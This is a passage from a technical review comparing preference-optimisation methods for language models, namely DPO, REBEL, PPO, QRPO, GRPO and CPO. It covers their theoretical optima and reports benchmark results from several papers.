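where ε is the average squared error in fitting the score gaps. *C* is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for an answer and the probability under the distribution that supplied the second answers. If that distribution never produces an answer that the comparison policy writes, *C* is infinite and the guarantee is empty, so fresh sampling doesn't remove the need for coverage.

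The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones, and most results are averages over three runs.

| Wins against human summaries (%) | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

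REBEL beat PPO by about 3 points on the two smaller models, but it moved further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.3 on the smallest. At 6.9B, the PPO figure comes from another paper, and the difference is well within the error. REBEL was also faster than PPO and used less memory in tests on the 2.8B model.

DPO trained on human preferences, while the online methods used a reward model, so the gap between DPO and PPO can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. The 2.8B DPO model got a slightly higher reward-model score than PPO, but its KL divergence from the reference model was more than twice as large and GPT-4 preferred its summaries much less often. This suggests that distance from the reference model mattered.

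Iterative DPO is the more useful comparison for graded scores because it followed REBEL's procedure, with fresh answers and the same reward model, but reduced each pair of scores to a hard label. REBEL's win rate was 7 to 8 points higher. Sun and colleagues had not tested DPO on fresh answers. REBEL's models had again moved a little further from their starting points, by 2.9 and 0.9 units of KL divergence, which may explain part of the gain.

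In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's first iteration and DPO trained on the same pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five answers from the starting model. REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3 per cent and DPO's was 44.9. The two scored nearly the same on the uncorrected win rate, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage to its use of the size of the score gaps, but the evidence for this is weaker than in the summarisation experiment.

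### When the RLHF optimum favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF agree only under an assumption that DPO's derivation leaves unstated. It is that the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy's formula shows when this fails:

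$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the worse answer. With η at 0.25 and β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the better answer's relative odds by 2.7 for pair A and by 90 for pair B, so it is still 368 times as likely to write the worse answer in pair A and 11 times as likely in pair B.

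DPO's loss depends only on improvement over the reference policy, so it can become small while the policy still favours the worse answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log of the probability ratio between the better and worse answers rises from −50 under the reference policy to −10. The margin is then 4, and both the loss and the weight on the pair have fallen to about 0.018, from 0.693 and 0.5 respectively, but the worse answer is still about 22,000 times as likely as the better one. Yang and colleagues describe policies as getting trapped in this region. The gradient still points in the right direction, but it may be too small to get the policy out before training ends.

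The assumption failed for 45.5 per cent of the pairs tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reference policy's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term in the formula averaged only 0.2. But log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long answer is usually much less probable than a short one, regardless of which is better. Many of the violations may therefore reflect differences in length and wording rather than a tendency of the model to write bad answers.

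Yang and colleagues' theorem, that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds, is too strong. The proof of the "if" part uses labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. The proof of the "only if" part instead treats the preferred answer as always winning, and shows that a larger margin then gives a lower DPO loss, which is true of every pair labelled this way, whether or not the assumption holds. They acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra doesn't depend on the assumption. With randomly drawn labels, DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when that optimum favours the worse answer.

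Graded scores do not remove the problem. A policy that matches every score gap reaches the RLHF optimum, and in the example above that policy still gives the worse answer a higher probability. Hard-label DPO would reverse this order if training continued long enough, but a soft label would pull the policy back before that happened. PPO has the same optimum as the soft-label loss, so switching to it doesn't help either. Making the better answer more probable requires a larger η/β, a better reference policy or an explicit constraint.

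Yang and colleagues propose a constraint, which leads to a loss they call constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It subtracts an offset from DPO's margin:

$$\gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

If computed as written, this offset is extremely large for any answer of ordinary length, so the training code presumably rescales the probabilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6 per cent on Arena-Hard when trained with CPO and 28.9 per cent when trained with DPO.

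They also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from a fifth of the data. Starting from that model, CPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO reached 17.2 per cent. CPO had scored 34.0 per cent with the ordinary reference policy and the same judge, so its win rate fell too. There is no matching figure for DPO, so it is hard to say how much more DPO lost. None of these tests included a loss with graded scores.

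### Fitting one answer at a time

DPO, REBEL and the soft-label loss need pairs of answers to cancel the unknown term β log *Z*(*x*) by subtraction. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows how to calculate this term instead, so that each answer can have its own target.

*Z*(*x*) is the average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's answers. Estimating it by sampling is impractical if a few rare answers have very high scores. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples.

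They therefore replace each score with its quantile *q*, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the judge's scale. The average then has an exact value:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The loss of quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) is a squared error for a single answer:

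$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\Big(q-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2$$

When β is 0.1, β log *Z* is 0.77, so an answer at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a median answer should fall to about 7 per cent of its reference probability. If a dataset contains two excellent answers to a prompt, both become more likely, whereas a pairwise loss may make one of them less likely. Fixed targets also keep the better answer's probability from falling along with the worse one's, without needing an SFT term.

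The quantile depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer doesn't have to choose η for each judge. However, it discards how far apart the judge's scores are. QRPO has the same optimum as PPO trained on quantiles, which is generally different from the optimum for the original scores.

Before training, the developer has to sample and score reference answers to each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20. With a single reference answer, *q* can only be 0 or 1, so it only indicates whether the training answer scored at least as high as that sample.

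The QRPO paper compares QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the best settings. The Magpie-Air dataset contains answers from a stronger model than either of the two starting models.

| Win rate (%) | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
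| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO had a clear lead with Llama on UltraFeedback, but little or no lead with Mistral. On programming problems, where the score is the share of tests a solution passes, it reached 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for DPO and 26.1 for REBEL. REBEL fits the actual score gaps, but it was never clearly ahead of DPO in these comparisons. All the methods learnt from stored answers or from answers the starting model had written in advance. Sun and colleagues also found squared error weak in this setting.

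The reward model in the chat tests was built to resist a bias towards long answers. Models trained with DPO and SimPO still showed this bias, while those trained with QRPO and REBEL showed much less. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that turning scores into hard labels brings the bias back. That explanation may hold for REBEL, but the QRPO models in this analysis were trained on Magpie-Air with only one reference answer per prompt, so their rewards were binary too. Giving each answer a separate target may have mattered more than grading. None of these tests included PPO or GRPO.

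### PPO and GRPO against DPO in experiments

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the answers' age. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with several versions of DPO. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model had written before training. The other versions updated the answer-writing model every few steps or at every step. For open-ended prompts, one reward model scored all the answers. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used them only to pick the best and worst answers.

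| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers made a far larger difference than choosing between DPO and GRPO, neither of which was consistently ahead. The same was true on 500 competition maths problems, where offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4 to 53.7 per cent and all the other methods reached between 57 and 59 per cent. Refreshing the answers only once in 100 steps was enough to reach that range, so a developer can generate answers in large batches and still get most of the benefit.

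Hard labels were therefore no disadvantage in this experiment, even compared with GRPO, which has access to the full scores. REBEL, by contrast, beat iterative DPO on summaries. The results may differ because GRPO and REBEL use scores differently, and because Lanchantin and colleagues always compared the best answer with the worst, which left few pairs with close scores, where grading could help.

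*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) offers another explanation for the advantage of repeated rounds. In its controlled experiments, a key factor was the separate preference model that labels the new answers. Zhang therefore trains such a model first and distils its probabilities into the policy offline, a form of soft labelling. In Zhang's theory, this method has a tighter error bound than hard-label DPO because its targets vary less. But a better labelling model cannot explain the results at Meta, where the same reward model labelled both the old and the new answers.

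Model size also affects the ranking. On grade-school maths, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that a form of GRPO scored slightly below the best offline methods with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO method scored 58.0 per cent, compared with 54.4 for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from them. They also ran 20 variants of DPO five times each at the larger size. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it did worse.

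DPO can still outperform GRPO when its pairs show exactly what the developer wants. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they have memorised. DPO brought them close to the maximum score on questions like those in its training data. Several versions of GRPO raised the measure they rewarded but barely improved this behaviour, so the result reflects the choice of reward as much as the algorithms.

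Recent reports from developers describe using DPO and GRPO, but not PPO in its original form. Matrenok and colleagues point out that Llama 3 was trained with several rounds of DPO, with new answers in each round. LLM-jp-4's team also used hard-label DPO, while NVIDIA's reports from June and October 2026 describe GRPO.
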